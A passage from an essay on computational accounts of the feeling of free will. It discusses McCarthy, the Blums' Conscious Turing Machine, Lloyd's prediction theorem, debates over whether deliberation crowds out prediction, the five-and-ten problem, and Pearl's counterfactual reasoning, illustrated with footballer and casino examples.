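She can therefore think "I can shoot, but I won't" without contradicting herself. McCarthy credited the phrase "I can, but I won't" to Sarah McCarthy, aged four, and used it to show that this kind of awareness doesn't require a very complex mind.

He thought this awareness would itself be useful to a robot. A robot that remembered its options could check whether it had just made a mistake and, if so, whether it could still reverse it. It could also detect that it had too few options and arrange to have more next time. Chess players think this way when they call a position "cramped", meaning that it offers few moves that aren't disastrous. The typical chess program of the time scored its moves one by one and kept only the scores, so it could not try to improve its set of options.

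McCarthy later proposed that one situation is at least as free as another if the agent can achieve from it, by a single action, everything it could achieve by a single action from the other. People usually prefer the freer situation, but they sometimes give up options on purpose, perhaps because they fear that they will want something different later. McCarthy said that he could not yet formalise when this makes sense. He also offered no experiment comparing robots with and without awareness of their choices, so his claim that this awareness is useful remained a design argument.

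### The Conscious Turing Machine

Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum, also computer scientists, reached a similar view from a mathematical model of consciousness called the Conscious Turing Machine. The model, described in *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021), simplifies the global workspace theory of the neuroscientist Bernard Baars. Baars compared the mind to a theatre, in which whatever is on stage is conscious and a large audience of unconscious specialists watches.

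In the machine, the audience consists of millions of processors, with no central processor in charge, and the stage is a memory that holds one small chunk of information at a time. At every tick of a clock, each processor submits a chunk with a number for its importance. The chunks compete in a knockout tournament, where a weighted coin toss decides each match so that more important chunks are more likely to win. The winner goes out to all the processors at once, and this broadcast is what the machine is conscious of. Processors can also form direct links that bypass the stage, and the machine is not conscious of the information they exchange this way.

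Suppose the machine is playing chess. The question "What move should I make?" wins the tournament, and every processor receives it. Some processors respond with possible moves. One of these moves wins and also goes to every processor, and other processors respond with what might happen after it. This continues until the machine settles on a move.

In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, Blum and Blum (2022) distinguish between free will, the exercise of free will, and the feeling of free will, which people often confuse. They define free will as the ability to violate physics, which nothing has. The exercise of free will is choosing the option that seems most useful from two or more. The feeling of free will is the conscious thinking that occurs while a machine works out the consequences of its options.

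This last definition makes the feeling of free will depend on time. If the world is deterministic, the machine's move is already settled when the question reaches the stage. But the machine has to compute the move before it can know it, and computing takes time. In the meantime, it knows that it has at least two options and that it will take whichever it finds best. If it could decide within a single tick, there would be no such interval and, on this account, no feeling of free will.

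The coin tosses are not essential. Blum and Blum replace them with a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient program can distinguish from real coin tosses. The machine is then deterministic, but it deliberates in the same way.

They define free will as something impossible, yet conclude that a deterministic machine can "rightly" believe in its own free will. These claims are compatible because the machine believes that it has choices, can evaluate them, and can take credit for the decision, all of which can be true in a deterministic world. It would be wrong if it believed that it could have moved differently with the same past and the same laws. Blum and Blum (2024), in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, instead use a compatibilist definition, in which the machine's free will is its knowledge that it can choose the most useful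 move. The machine is the same in both papers, so the change is mostly one of wording.

The Blums' account also covers the sense of agency, which McCarthy's formulas leave out. One processor, whose work is spread across all the others, maintains a model of the world that includes a simple sketch of the machine. If the thought of moving a leg is regularly followed by the leg moving, the model labels the leg as "self". Thinking about lifting a rock does not lift it, so the rock never gets the label. The model also labels the machine as in the middle of choosing. Most of the work behind a decision never reaches the stage, so a move can seem to come from nowhere, but the machine still knows that the move came from inside itself.

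If somebody had installed an extra processor whose chunks always won, the machine would be wrong to take credit for its decisions. Blum and Blum say that such a machine would not be deliberating autonomously. Frankfurt's example suggests an exception when the extra processor stands by and never has to submit a chunk, because the machine's own processors still produce the decision.

### Does a chess program feel free?

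Chess programs weigh moves, but few people think they feel free. This would be a serious problem for the view if it held that weighing options is enough to produce the feeling. McCarthy accepted that chess programs have free will in his simple sense, but said that they are not conscious of it. They compare moves without representing that they have a choice. The Blums could give a similar answer, since an ordinary chess program has no broadcast and no model of itself as choosing.

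McCarthy also held that behaviour alone cannot show whether a system weighs options. A noughts-and-crosses program can compare the consequences of each move, or it can look up each position in a table, and an opponent could not tell the difference. Only the program that compares consequences has free will in his sense. He thought a table for the whole of chess was infeasible, and conjectured that any successful chess program would have to consider alternatives.

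Neural networks have made this conjecture harder to assess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on ten million games in which a strong conventional engine had scored every legal move. The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people without searching through future moves. It still fits McCarthy's idea fairly well, because it scores each legal move and plays the highest-scoring one. But part of another system, Leela Chess Zero, assigns a probability to each move directly from the position. In the same researchers' tournament, that part alone was rated 2292, against 2299 for their network. With search added, Leela reached 2858. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, a later study of chess networks, also notes that looking ahead beats predicting the move directly. So explicit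 look-ahead helps a great deal, but a program can play very well without it.

Such a network might still weigh moves internally. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced how information flows through a version of Leela's network during a single pass. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of about 29 per cent, and two other captures 36 and 26 per cent. The researchers found largely parallel pathways for the different candidate moves. Some of these pathways carried information about which squares a bishop controlled and which an enemy rook defended. This somewhat resembles weighing, but it is unclear whether it counts as working out consequences in McCarthy's sense.

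The performance of chess networks also weakens a test that McCarthy proposed for apes. An ape pushes a lever left or right to release a prize, which bounces off six baffles and ends up with either that ape or a rival. The baffles can be set in 64 ways. If the ape learned from 32 settings and then got the other 32 right without trial and error, McCarthy thought we could reasonably conclude that it was following the bounces in its mind. But chess networks also do well in positions they never saw in training, without a built-in step for following consequences. An ape's success on new settings would be some evidence that it weighs options, but researchers would need to look inside its brain to be sure.

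The objection still applies if we give the chess program the missing awareness. Many programs can display their best few moves with a score for each. A programmer could easily make one also display "I could have taken the rook, but I preferred the queen" only when that is true. This seems very unlikely to make the program feel anything.

McCarthy could reply that the program doesn't know the information just because it displays it. It would need to use the information, for example to notice that its position is cramped or to learn from the move it rejected. The Blums would add that the information must reach all of the machine's processors, including those that maintain its model of itself. Both replies make the view more plausible, but they also change it, because weighing options and having access to the result would no longer be enough. We would need to know how much more the machine must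 do with the information.

### The feeling and reports of it

Even a program that made full use of its knowledge might only report that it had options, without feeling free. McCarthy thought that the human sensation of free will consists of a report of one's choices, "whether given externally or contemplated internally", so that explaining the report leaves nothing further to explain. But someone who doubts that the program feels anything will also doubt this claim, and McCarthy did not argue for it at length.

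Blum and Blum place their theory close to illusionism, the view that consciousness seems to have special properties that it does not really have. They compare it to a film, which is a series of still pictures but looks continuous. The individual processors feel nothing, but the machine as a whole feels free because its model of itself represents it as choosing, and all the processors receive this information. On this view, we should stop looking for an extra ingredient, just as we don't look for real motion between the frames. Critics can answer that the film looks continuous to a viewer, and that their question was whether anything can look or feel a certain way to the machine.

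In their 2024 paper, the Blums distinguish receiving a broadcast from becoming aware of what it means, which requires all the processors to look up its contents. They take it as an axiom that this second step produces a subjective experience. Their model, the Conscious Turing Machine, therefore assumes that the machine has experiences and cannot be used to show that it does. An axiom is a legitimate starting point for a mathematical model, and *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes this one as a deliberately minimal model of a conscious system.

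Building the machine would not settle this either. In *CTM-AI* (2026), Yu, Zhao and colleagues, including both Blums, built a working version in which fewer than ten processors, such as language models and web tools, are typically active. It scored about 72 per cent on a sarcasm-detection test and outperformed other systems at using software tools. These results show that the design is useful for solving problems, but they would be the same whether or not the system felt anything.

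The view is more convincing when it explains what the feeling is about. If a person has access to a list of options before deciding, we would expect those options to seem open. McCarthy and the Blums make slightly different predictions about when the feeling arises. McCarthy traces it to the stage at which the options have been identified, so it could arise before any weighing begins, while the Blums tie it to working out consequences. People in the sled study felt that they could go either way, though they had little reason to prefer left or right. This fits McCarthy's version better, although some of them may have weighed the two paths anyway.

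The Blums also say that a machine that knew it was damaged but felt no pain would not be motivated to look after itself. They point to pain asymbolia, a condition in which people recognise pain but are not bothered by it. They give no comparable case for free will, which would have to be someone who knew that she could pass or shoot, and could compare the two, but did not feel that either was open to her. If she chose and learned as well as anyone else, then choosing and learning would need only the knowledge, not the feeling.

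## The view that feeling free comes from not knowing one's own choice in advance

An agent that is still working out what to do does not yet know what it will do. Some scientists and philosophers think the feeling of freedom comes from this ignorance. On their view, the footballer feels that she could pass or shoot because she can't know which she will do until she has decided. They have tried to show that her ignorance is unavoidable, even in a deterministic world.

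### Telling people what they will choose

In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, the British brain scientist Donald MacKay imagined someone about to choose between porridge and prunes for breakfast. An observer knows the complete state of her brain and everything that could affect it, and can calculate without limit. If her brain is deterministic, he can predict what she will eat, as long as he doesn't tell her. But if he shows her his prediction, reading it changes her brain, so she is no longer in the state he based it on. He could try to allow for that change, but that would give him a new prediction, and reading that one would have a new effect. MacKay credited the basic point to the philosopher Karl Popper, who made it in 1950.

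MacKay used this to separate voluntary actions from involuntary ones. A patient's knee jerks even if a doctor tells her that it is about to, but if someone tells her that she is about to choose porridge, she can take this as an invitation to make up her mind. MacKay thought that the freedom people feel when choosing is their conscious power to defy anyone to tell them what they will choose. The silent observer leaves them this power but denies them the opportunity to use it.

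The observer's calculation doesn't have to go on forever, though. A diner might eat whatever the observer announces, and then either announcement would come true. To guarantee that every announcement fails, we need an agent that always defies it, such as a robot footballer built to do the opposite of any prediction on its screen.

| Prediction on the screen | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| "You will pass" | Shoots |
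| "You will shoot" | Passes |

The robot is deterministic, and its designer knows what it will do in response to either message. She could write a correct prediction and seal it in an envelope, but she can't put a correct one on the screen, however much she knows about the robot.

This robot could be built with a single switch, and few people would think it felt free. So the power to defy predictions cannot be enough to make an agent feel free. MacKay said the power had to be conscious, but he didn't explain what being conscious of it involves.

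### Lloyd's theorem

In MacKay's example, somebody else makes the prediction. In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) asks whether agents could predict their own decisions. He calls anything that makes decisions a "decider" and considers only yes-or-no problems. A decider may answer yes, answer no, or go on thinking forever. Lloyd assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the laws of physics, so we can treat any physical decider as a program and number each program.

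His argument adapts Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. This is known as the halting problem. In outline:

1. Suppose there is a perfect predictor. Given any decider and any problem, it always correctly reports "yes", "no" or "never answers".
2. Build a contrarian decider. Given a number k, it asks the predictor what decider k will answer when its problem is the number k.
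3. If the predictor reports "yes", the contrarian answers no. If the predictor reports anything else, the contrarian answers yes.
4. The contrarian is also a program, so it has a number, c. Give it the number c as its problem.
5. The contrarian now asks the predictor about itself and does something else. Whatever the predictor reported was wrong, so there is no perfect predictor.

The contrarian is the stubborn robot again, except that it fetches the prediction for itself. Adding randomness to the deciders doesn't rescue the predictor.

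Real agents can't think for ever, so Lloyd also considers deciders with a time limit, and counts no answer in time as a no. A perfect predictor is then possible, because it can run any decider until the time is up and check the result. But the predictor can't always finish within the same time limit. If it could, the contrarian could consult it, reverse its answer and still be in time, which would lead to the same contradiction. Any general method of prediction must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider does. Lloyd applies the same reasoning to a decider that answers questions about its own decisions, and concludes that simulating oneself is less efficient than simply deciding.

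These theorems show that any method that has to work for every decider and every problem fails, or is late, in some cases. They don't show that the footballer's choice is one of those cases, and Lloyd accepts that some decisions are predictable. Yet he also says that no decider can know in general what her decision will be without effectively simulating the whole process. This is true of a method that must never fail, but many everyday choices can be predicted by shortcuts.

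For years, Lloyd and his wife had lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time and then always order the same half plate of chile rellenos. Until he ordered, he felt that anything was possible, but his wife knew exactly what he would have. She didn't need to simulate his brain, because she could remember his previous lunches, as he could have done too. So he felt free even though his choice was easy to predict, perhaps because he wasn't trying to predict it.

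The essayist Brian Tomasik (2014) suggests a simpler reason why people can't always predict their own choices. When a decision is close, some of a person's neurons can't reliably predict what the whole brain will do, just as pollsters can't reliably predict a close election. This explanation probably fits the footballer better than the halting problem does, though it doesn't prove that prediction is impossible.

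### Lloyd's four questions

Lloyd ends with a test that a person or machine can take to find out whether it is likely to believe that it has free will:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I make my decisions by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Anything that truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe it has free will. Lloyd says anything that answers yes to all four is lying. A thermostat is a decider, because it takes in the temperature and decides whether to turn on the heating, but it is too simple to model itself. A phone's operating system decides which programs run, has to set aside memory for itself as well as for them, and can't predict the results of its decisions before working them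 out. Lloyd thinks it seems to meet all the criteria, though he adds that it need not be conscious.

Lloyd wants agents to give themselves the test, because the answer matters mainly to them. He accepts that some may cheat, since a very simple device could be built to answer "yes, yes, yes, no" to any four questions. But even honest answers wouldn't show that an agent believed it was free. An operating system could be unable to predict its decisions and have no representation of that inability, let alone any feeling about it. The theorems are about what deciders can't compute, while the claim that people feel free because of this is Lloyd's hypothesis, and he offers no experiment to test it.

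Blum and Blum reject the hypothesis, although they describe their general position as similar to his. They agree that an agent doesn't consciously know its decision until it has made it, but they think the feeling of freedom comes from recognising that there are choices and that selecting one will take more computation. Sneezing supports their view, because people can't predict their next sneeze but don't feel that it is up to them. If not knowing what we will do makes us feel free, it must be because our own decision will settle what we do.

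Lloyd's theorem doesn't explain why people feel that they settle their own choices. An idea in Krumm and Müller's *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (2021) might help. They imagine a cook called John, who makes an omelette with maple syrup one morning because he remembers his late Canadian wife. Overnight, scientists have scanned his brain and apartment and set up a computer, locked in a safe, to simulate what he will do. Krumm and Müller argue that whether John is free can't depend on whether the computer finishes before or after breakfast. They think it matters more whether the computer could get the right answer without containing anything that corresponds to his thoughts about his wife. If it couldn't, there is good reason to call those thoughts the source of the omelette. Krumm and Müller conjecture that, for most computations, reproducing the results requires going through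 copies of the steps. They couldn't prove the conjecture and had trouble even stating it precisely.

### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Lloyd argues that predicting one's own choice can take too long. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn see a problem even when prediction would be easy. The footballer may know that she has passed in nine out of ten such situations, but they hold that she still shouldn't think, while deciding, that she is 90 per cent likely to pass. Levi's slogan for this was "deliberation crowds out prediction". *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) points out that whether an agent can assign probabilities to her own options is a different question from whether anyone could always predict a free agent.

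In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that people who are choosing do not give any of their options a probability of zero or one. The strong thesis is that they do not give their options any probabilities at all.

Spohn's argument for the strong thesis starts from the idea that we can measure how probable someone thinks something is by the bets she would accept. Suppose a diner prefers white wine to red, and the difference is worth four dollars to her. Someone offers her a bet that costs ten dollars and pays fifteen if she orders red. She would gain five dollars, which is more than the four she gives up by not having white, so she takes the bet and orders red. If the bet instead costs four dollars and pays six, the odds are the same, but she would gain only two dollars, so she refuses and orders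 white. Her response depends on how much she could gain rather than on the odds, so we can't use it to measure how likely she thought she was to order red.

Levi's argument, which he defends in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), also uses bets. Suppose the footballer prefers passing, and someone offers her a bet that pays ten pounds if she passes. She can make sure she wins, so she should be willing to pay anything up to ten pounds for it. If her bets measure her probabilities, she must be certain that she will pass. But then, by the weak thesis, shooting is no longer one of her options. The same would happen whenever one option was best, so rules for choosing rationally would never have a worse option to rule out. Levi concludes that she should not assign probabilities to her own options while she deliberates.

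Rabinowicz replies that these arguments show only that bets are a bad way to measure such probabilities. Offering the diner money to order red makes her more likely to order it, just as a hot thermometer warms the water it is meant to measure. He also thinks Levi is too quick to infer that someone willing to do two things together is willing to do one of them by itself. A driver behind a slow lorry may be happy to pull out and accelerate, but she won't want to accelerate if she might fail to pull out. Similarly, the footballer may be happy to bet on a pass and then pass, but she shouldn't pay nearly ten pounds for the bet if she might shoot. Levi answers that if she controls what she does, betting and passing is a single option she can choose, and that if she doesn't, she isn't deliberating about what to do.

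In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, the philosopher Alan Hájek finds it obvious that people can judge how likely they are to take their own options. A diner who is still choosing can think she is more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and far more likely to have either than a shot of petrol. Somebody who spends weeks choosing between two jobs may come to think she is more likely to take one of them when the employer raises the salary by $10,000. Hájek also notes that the strong thesis has odd consequences. If a man knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq on holiday, the thesis implies that while he is deciding, he can't have any view about how likely she is to worry.

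Levi argues that such probabilities are useless for deliberation, because people should choose the best option however likely they are to choose it. He does not argue that the probabilities are contradictory. Rabinowicz thinks they could be useful, since someone who sees that she is very unlikely to take an unattractive option can spend less time considering it. The objection from everyday life seems more important for the sense of free will. If people can think they will probably choose the red wine and still feel able to choose the white, feeling free doesn't require complete ignorance of what one will do.

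### Epistemic freedom

David Velleman offers a more precise idea in his essay "Epistemic Freedom". Suppose that the footballer would pass if she concluded "I will pass" and shoot if she concluded "I will shoot". Her coach has to predict what she will do from the evidence, but she can reach either conclusion without being wrong, because reaching it makes it true. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom. He thinks that people mistake it for a different kind of openness, in which the past leaves it unsettled what will happen. An agent whose actions were determined by the past could still have epistemic freedom.

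Epistemic freedom also seems to end about where control ends. Nobody can make it rain by concluding that it will, and a player who always panics at the thought of shooting may conclude "I will shoot" and be wrong.

*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) describes how the decision theorist James Joyce uses this idea against Levi. In Joyce's model, the footballer becomes more confident that she will decide to pass as passing looks better to her, and she has decided once she is certain. Basing a belief about what will happen on what she wants would normally be wishful thinking, but this belief makes itself true, so it counts as evidence for itself. Joyce concludes that she can set aside other evidence about what she is likely to do, such as her record of passing.

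Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. For Joyce, a person's half-formed intention to pass is a kind of belief about what she will do. Levi's side doesn't call it a belief. Both sides can agree that she doesn't make up her mind by looking at evidence about herself. Liu and Price find a similar view in Jenann Ismael's work on decision and the open future. Ismael compares deciding to a performative statement such as "I promise", which is true because somebody says it. She calls choices "wild cards" because the usual rules of evidence don't apply to them.

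It is less clear that epistemic freedom explains the feeling. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* argues that accounts based on a lack of constraint face serious problems, and that ignorance is a more promising explanation. On this account, agents seem free partly because their evidence does not settle what they will decide.

Pamela Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, also challenges the ignorance account. She argues that people can be certain what they will decide and still have a decision to make. In one of her examples, someone who keeps skipping his morning walk pays neuroscientists to make sure he decides to go at 7:30 every day. One cold morning he decides to stay on the sofa, although he is still confident that the neuroscientists will succeed. At 7:30 he thinks he may as well go, and he goes. He knew he would decide to walk, but he still had to make the decision, and he could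 make it without forgetting what he knew.

Hieronymi argues that people can be certain about a choice they haven't yet made. In one example, a woman's best friend confidently predicts that the woman will adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend's judgement, so she is confident too, but she still has to decide, because she hasn't yet come to see the reasons the way her friend expects her to.

People can also be uncertain about something their decisions can't affect. Hieronymi imagines someone with a genetic condition that has a 30 per cent chance of becoming a fatal illness, whatever he does. He doesn't know whether he will become ill, but he has nothing to decide. For Hieronymi, treating the future as open means seeing it as depending partly on one's decision, rather than being uncertain about it.

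This is a serious problem for the view that options seem open only because we don't know which one we will take. But Hieronymi mainly discusses what people can reasonably believe while they decide, and people might still feel less free when they are certain what they will choose. Researchers could test this by asking people, before a real choice, how sure they are of what they will choose and how able they feel to choose something else.

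### The five-and-ten problem

Even if an agent could be certain of its choice in advance, it might be better off without that certainty. Decision theorists use the five-and-ten problem to show how agents that reason by proof can go wrong.

A robot can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, which tells it to spend some time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get x dollars, and if I take the ten, I get y dollars", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

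This looks safe because the ten is worth more, but it may not be, because of the following statement P: "If the robot takes the five, it gets five dollars, and if it takes the ten, it gets nothing."

1. Suppose there is a proof of P that the robot can find in time. Then it takes the five.
2. It gets five dollars, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take the ten. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
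4. So if P has such a proof, P is true. The robot's own logic can prove this by going through steps 1 to 3.
5. By a result called Löb's theorem, a logic that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. (Because the robot's time is limited, it needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.)
6. So there is a proof of P. If the robot searches for long enough, it finds a proof of this kind and takes the five.

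The robot has proved only true statements. It is true that the robot gets nothing if it takes the ten, but only because it never takes the ten. A conclusion that makes itself true can therefore lead to a bad choice. The robot would also have been right if it had concluded that it would take the ten, but it reached the worse conclusion first and acted on it.

One fix is the chicken rule, named after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Before comparing the bills, the robot looks for a proof that it won't take a particular bill. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that bill.

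The rule blocks the argument at step 4. The robot already knows that if it takes the ten, it gets ten dollars. If it could also prove P, it could combine the two to prove that it won't take the ten, since it can't get both ten dollars and nothing. The rule would then require it to take the ten, which would make P false. So a proof of P would no longer make P true. As long as the robot's logic proves only true statements and its first search is thorough enough, it will never find a proof that it won't take a particular bill. It then compares the bills properly and takes the ten.

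The robot now resembles the one that did the opposite of any prediction on its screen, but it would defy only a proof that it won't take some action. It is still deterministic, and an observer who assumes that its logic is reliable can prove that it will take the ten. The robot can't prove this before it chooses, so it has to treat taking either bill as possible, and this leads it to a better choice.

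Agents that use McCarthy's formulas don't need the chicken rule, because the formulas give each action a result whether or not the agent performs it. But agents that use probabilities can run into a problem similar to the one the rule avoids. The usual formula for the chance of a goal if the footballer shoots is the probability that she shoots and scores, divided by the probability that she shoots. If she is certain that she won't shoot, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer. Suppose instead that she gives shooting a probability of 0.01, and shooting and scoring a probability of 0.002. The formula then gives the shot a 20 per cent chance of a goal, which she can compare with the pass. So she can be almost sure that she will pass and still compare the two options, provided she does not rule out the shot completely.

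## The view that feeling free helps agents learn and correct one another

The computer scientist Judea Pearl thinks the best clue so far to what the sense of free will is for comes from remarks like "You should have shot!", which a coach might shout at a footballer after a defender intercepts her pass. The remark would be odd if she could only have passed. By then, it no longer matters whether she could have known in advance that she would pass.

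In a 2018 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning about probabilities and causes, said that evolution had found the sensation of free will "computationally desirable". He expected robots to have it too, and thought the first evidence would be robots telling one another things like "You should have done better". If the robots in a football team began to complain that a teammate should have passed, he said, we would know that they had a sensation of free will. "You should have" implies that the teammate could have controlled whatever urges made it do something else. He expected the robots to play better football after the complaints began.

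Pearl inferred that the sensation of free will must have a function because evolution gave it to people, but he did not say what that function is. His conclusion doesn't follow, because the sensation could be a by-product, like the thump of the heart. Pearl's lecture slides *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will* call free will an illusion and list what a computational model of it would have to explain, including which mental activity produces the illusion, whether people could do without it, and what it is useful for.

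In AI Podcast's *Judea Pearl*, he was also more cautious about the robots. He said that no test of free will exists yet, and he left open whether robots that reproach one another would play better than robots that don't. Researchers have since begun experiments on responsibility in teams of AI agents, but these don't compare agents that feel free with agents that don't.

Judea Pearl's best guess is that the sense of free will helps agents communicate. A coach who sees a robot keep the ball too long can't rewrite its software without knowing how it works. The coach can say "You should have passed", which is enough if the robot knows itself well enough to find the part responsible and adjust it. To do this, the robot needs what Pearl calls a blueprint of itself, a rough model of its own abilities and desires. He told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *Judea Pearl on Cause and Effect*, that a robot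 with such a blueprint could ask what made it act as it did. It could also understand another robot's mistake by recognising that it would have done the same.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

To use the coach's remark, the robot has to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently. Pearl distinguishes this from two easier tasks. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call the three tasks "seeing", "doing" and "imagining". Pearl (2012), in *The Mechanization of Causal Inference*, explains them with the example of a slippery pavement that either rain or a garden sprinkler could have made wet. People use the sprinkler mostly in the dry season.

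| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The pavement is slippery and the sprinkler is off. Did it rain? | Probably, since the sprinkler can't explain the slipperiness. |
| Doing | If I turn the sprinkler on, will rain become less likely? | No, but the pavement will get wet. |
| Imagining | The sprinkler is on and the pavement is wet. Would it be wet if the sprinkler had been off? | Probably not, since a running sprinkler suggests that it is the dry season. |

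Confusing seeing with doing leads to bad decisions. Suppose shots from the edge of the penalty area rarely score, mainly because players usually shoot from there when defenders have surrounded them. Seeing a player shoot from there is then evidence that she is surrounded. But a player with plenty of space would be wrong to pass just because such shots rarely score, since deciding to shoot doesn't surround her with defenders.

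To answer all three kinds of question, Pearl uses a structural causal model. It contains background variables, whose causes the model leaves out, and an equation for each of the other variables that gives its value in terms of its causes. Unlike equations in ordinary algebra, these have a direction, from cause to effect. In Pearl's example, a weight X of 1 hangs from a spring whose length Y is twice the weight, so the equations are X = 1 and Y = 2X. The equations X = Y/2 and Y = X + 1 have the same solution, a weight of 1 and a length of 2. To work out how long the spring would have been if the weight had been 3, we replace the equation for X with X = 3 and keep the equation for Y. The first pair then gives a length of 6, which is right, and the second gives 4, which is wrong.

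Computing a counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Use what actually happened to work out the likely background conditions.
2. Replace the equation for whatever we are imagining to be different, and keep all the others.
3. Solve the new equations under the background conditions from step 1.

In the sprinkler story, we infer in step 1 that the season is probably dry, switch the sprinkler off in step 2, and find in step 3 that the pavement is dry.

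Step 2 of the calculation comes closest to the sense of free will. When the footballer imagines shooting, she removes whatever made her pass and sets her action to "shoot". Pearl's slides show the same act in two diagrams. He labels it a compelled act, or an "explained reaction", when an arrow leads to it from its causes, and a free act, or a decision, when that arrow is missing. This suggests that an act seems free to an agent because the agent represents it without its causes when choosing or learning. But the same replacement works for the sprinkler, which nobody thinks is free, so leaving out the causes can't be the whole explanation.

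### What the footballer should learn

Suppose the goalkeeper is off his line in three out of ten attacks like this one. When he is, a shot is likely to go in over his head. Otherwise, the footballer does better to pass. She hasn't looked, so she doesn't know where he is.

| What she does | Chance of a goal if he is off his line | Chance of a goal if he is on his line | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
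| Shoots | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.31 |
| Passes | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| Looks, then takes the better option | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.52 |

The overall chance for a shot is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, and the others work the same way. Without looking, she is right to pass. When the pass fails, she can go through the three steps to work out what would have happened if she had shot:

1. The goalkeeper was off his line and a pass would fail with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. He was on his line and a pass would fail with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Since the pass did fail, the chance that he was off his line is now 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.42), or about 0.36.
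2. She replaces the pass with a shot.
3. The shot would have scored with probability 0.36 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.1, or about 0.35.

So she might well have scored by shooting, whereas the pass didn't lead to a goal. But "you should have shot" is bad advice. If she followed it and always shot without looking, her chance of a goal would fall from 0.34 to 0.31. "You should have looked" is much more useful, because looking raises her chance to 0.52. If looking delayed her a little, it would still be worth doing unless the delay cut her chance by more than 0.18.

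Looking was less likely than shooting to have saved this attack. If she had looked and seen the goalkeeper on his line, she would have made the same pass and lost the ball anyway. Looking would have helped only if he was off his line, so it would have led to a goal with probability 0.36 × 0.8, or about 0.29. A player who always regretted not taking the action most likely to have saved the last attack would therefore learn the wrong lesson.

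The figure of 0.35 also assumes that, once we know where the goalkeeper was, whatever spoiled the pass is unrelated to how a shot would have gone. Without this assumption, the same table is consistent with any answer from about 0.27 to 0.47. The footballer could play thousands of matches and learn every number in the table without finding out which answer is right, because she can never pass and shoot in the same attack. This fits a mathematical result that Pearl described to Carroll, that moving from one of the three levels to the next requires assumptions that belong to the higher one.

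But the advice to look does not need that assumption. The figure of 0.52 describes what happens when players look, so it belongs to doing rather than imagining. The coach could equally well shout "Next time, look!" The words "should have" help the player identify which decision the coach means, and she can fill in the details from memory. As Pearl says, this saves the coach from spelling them out, but it doesn't obviously require either of them to believe, or feel, that she could have looked.

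The philosopher Tim Maudlin goes further and denies that imagining is a separate level. In his Boston Review piece on *The Book of Why*, by Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie, he describes someone holding a precious lamp over a stone floor when a fly starts buzzing around her head. She doesn't swat the fly, because she foresees that letting go of the lamp would break it. She is then already committed to the counterfactual that the lamp would have broken if she had let go. Maudlin therefore thinks that anyone who can think about causes can also think about counterfactuals.

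The lamp example makes the two levels look more alike than they are, because the lamp would break whatever else was true. For the footballer, a shot has a 0.31 chance of scoring before she acts and a 0.35 chance when she looks back, because she has learned something about the goalkeeper from the failed pass. Still, Maudlin's point makes it harder to see Pearl's robots as having something that simpler planners lack, because a robot that compares a pass with a shot in advance already has most of what it needs to say "I should have shot".

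### A gambler who consults his own intention

Pearl has also worked on a case in which an agent benefits from thinking about a choice before making it final. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a hypothetical greedy casino with two slot machines. The casino has found that gamblers' choices depend on whether they are drunk and whether a machine is blinking, though the gamblers don't realise this. Half the gamblers are drunk and half the machines are blinking, independently of each other. The casino sets its machines to detect both facts and adjust the odds.

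| Gambler | Machine blinking? | Machine the gambler prefers | Chance of winning on that machine | Chance of winning on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | No | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Yes | 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Drunk | No | 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Drunk | Yes | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The four situations are equally common, so gamblers who follow their intuition win 15 per cent of the time. The law requires at least 30 per cent. When inspectors send gamblers to machines at random, the gamblers win exactly 30 per cent of the time, so the casino passes the inspection. The two machines also look equally good whether someone watches the gamblers or experiments on them, so an ordinary learning program does no better than choosing between the machines at random.

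But suppose a gambler stops just before playing, notices which machine he was about to choose, and plays the other one. He wins 45 per cent of the time. He doesn't need to know that drink or blinking lights have anything to do with it, because his intention already carries information about them. The 2015 study doesn't print the figure of 45 per cent, but it is the average of the last column above, and Bareinboim and colleagues state it in their 2026 introduction. (One line of that introduction gives 15 per cent for ignoring the intention, but its own table gives 30, which is what the odds imply.)

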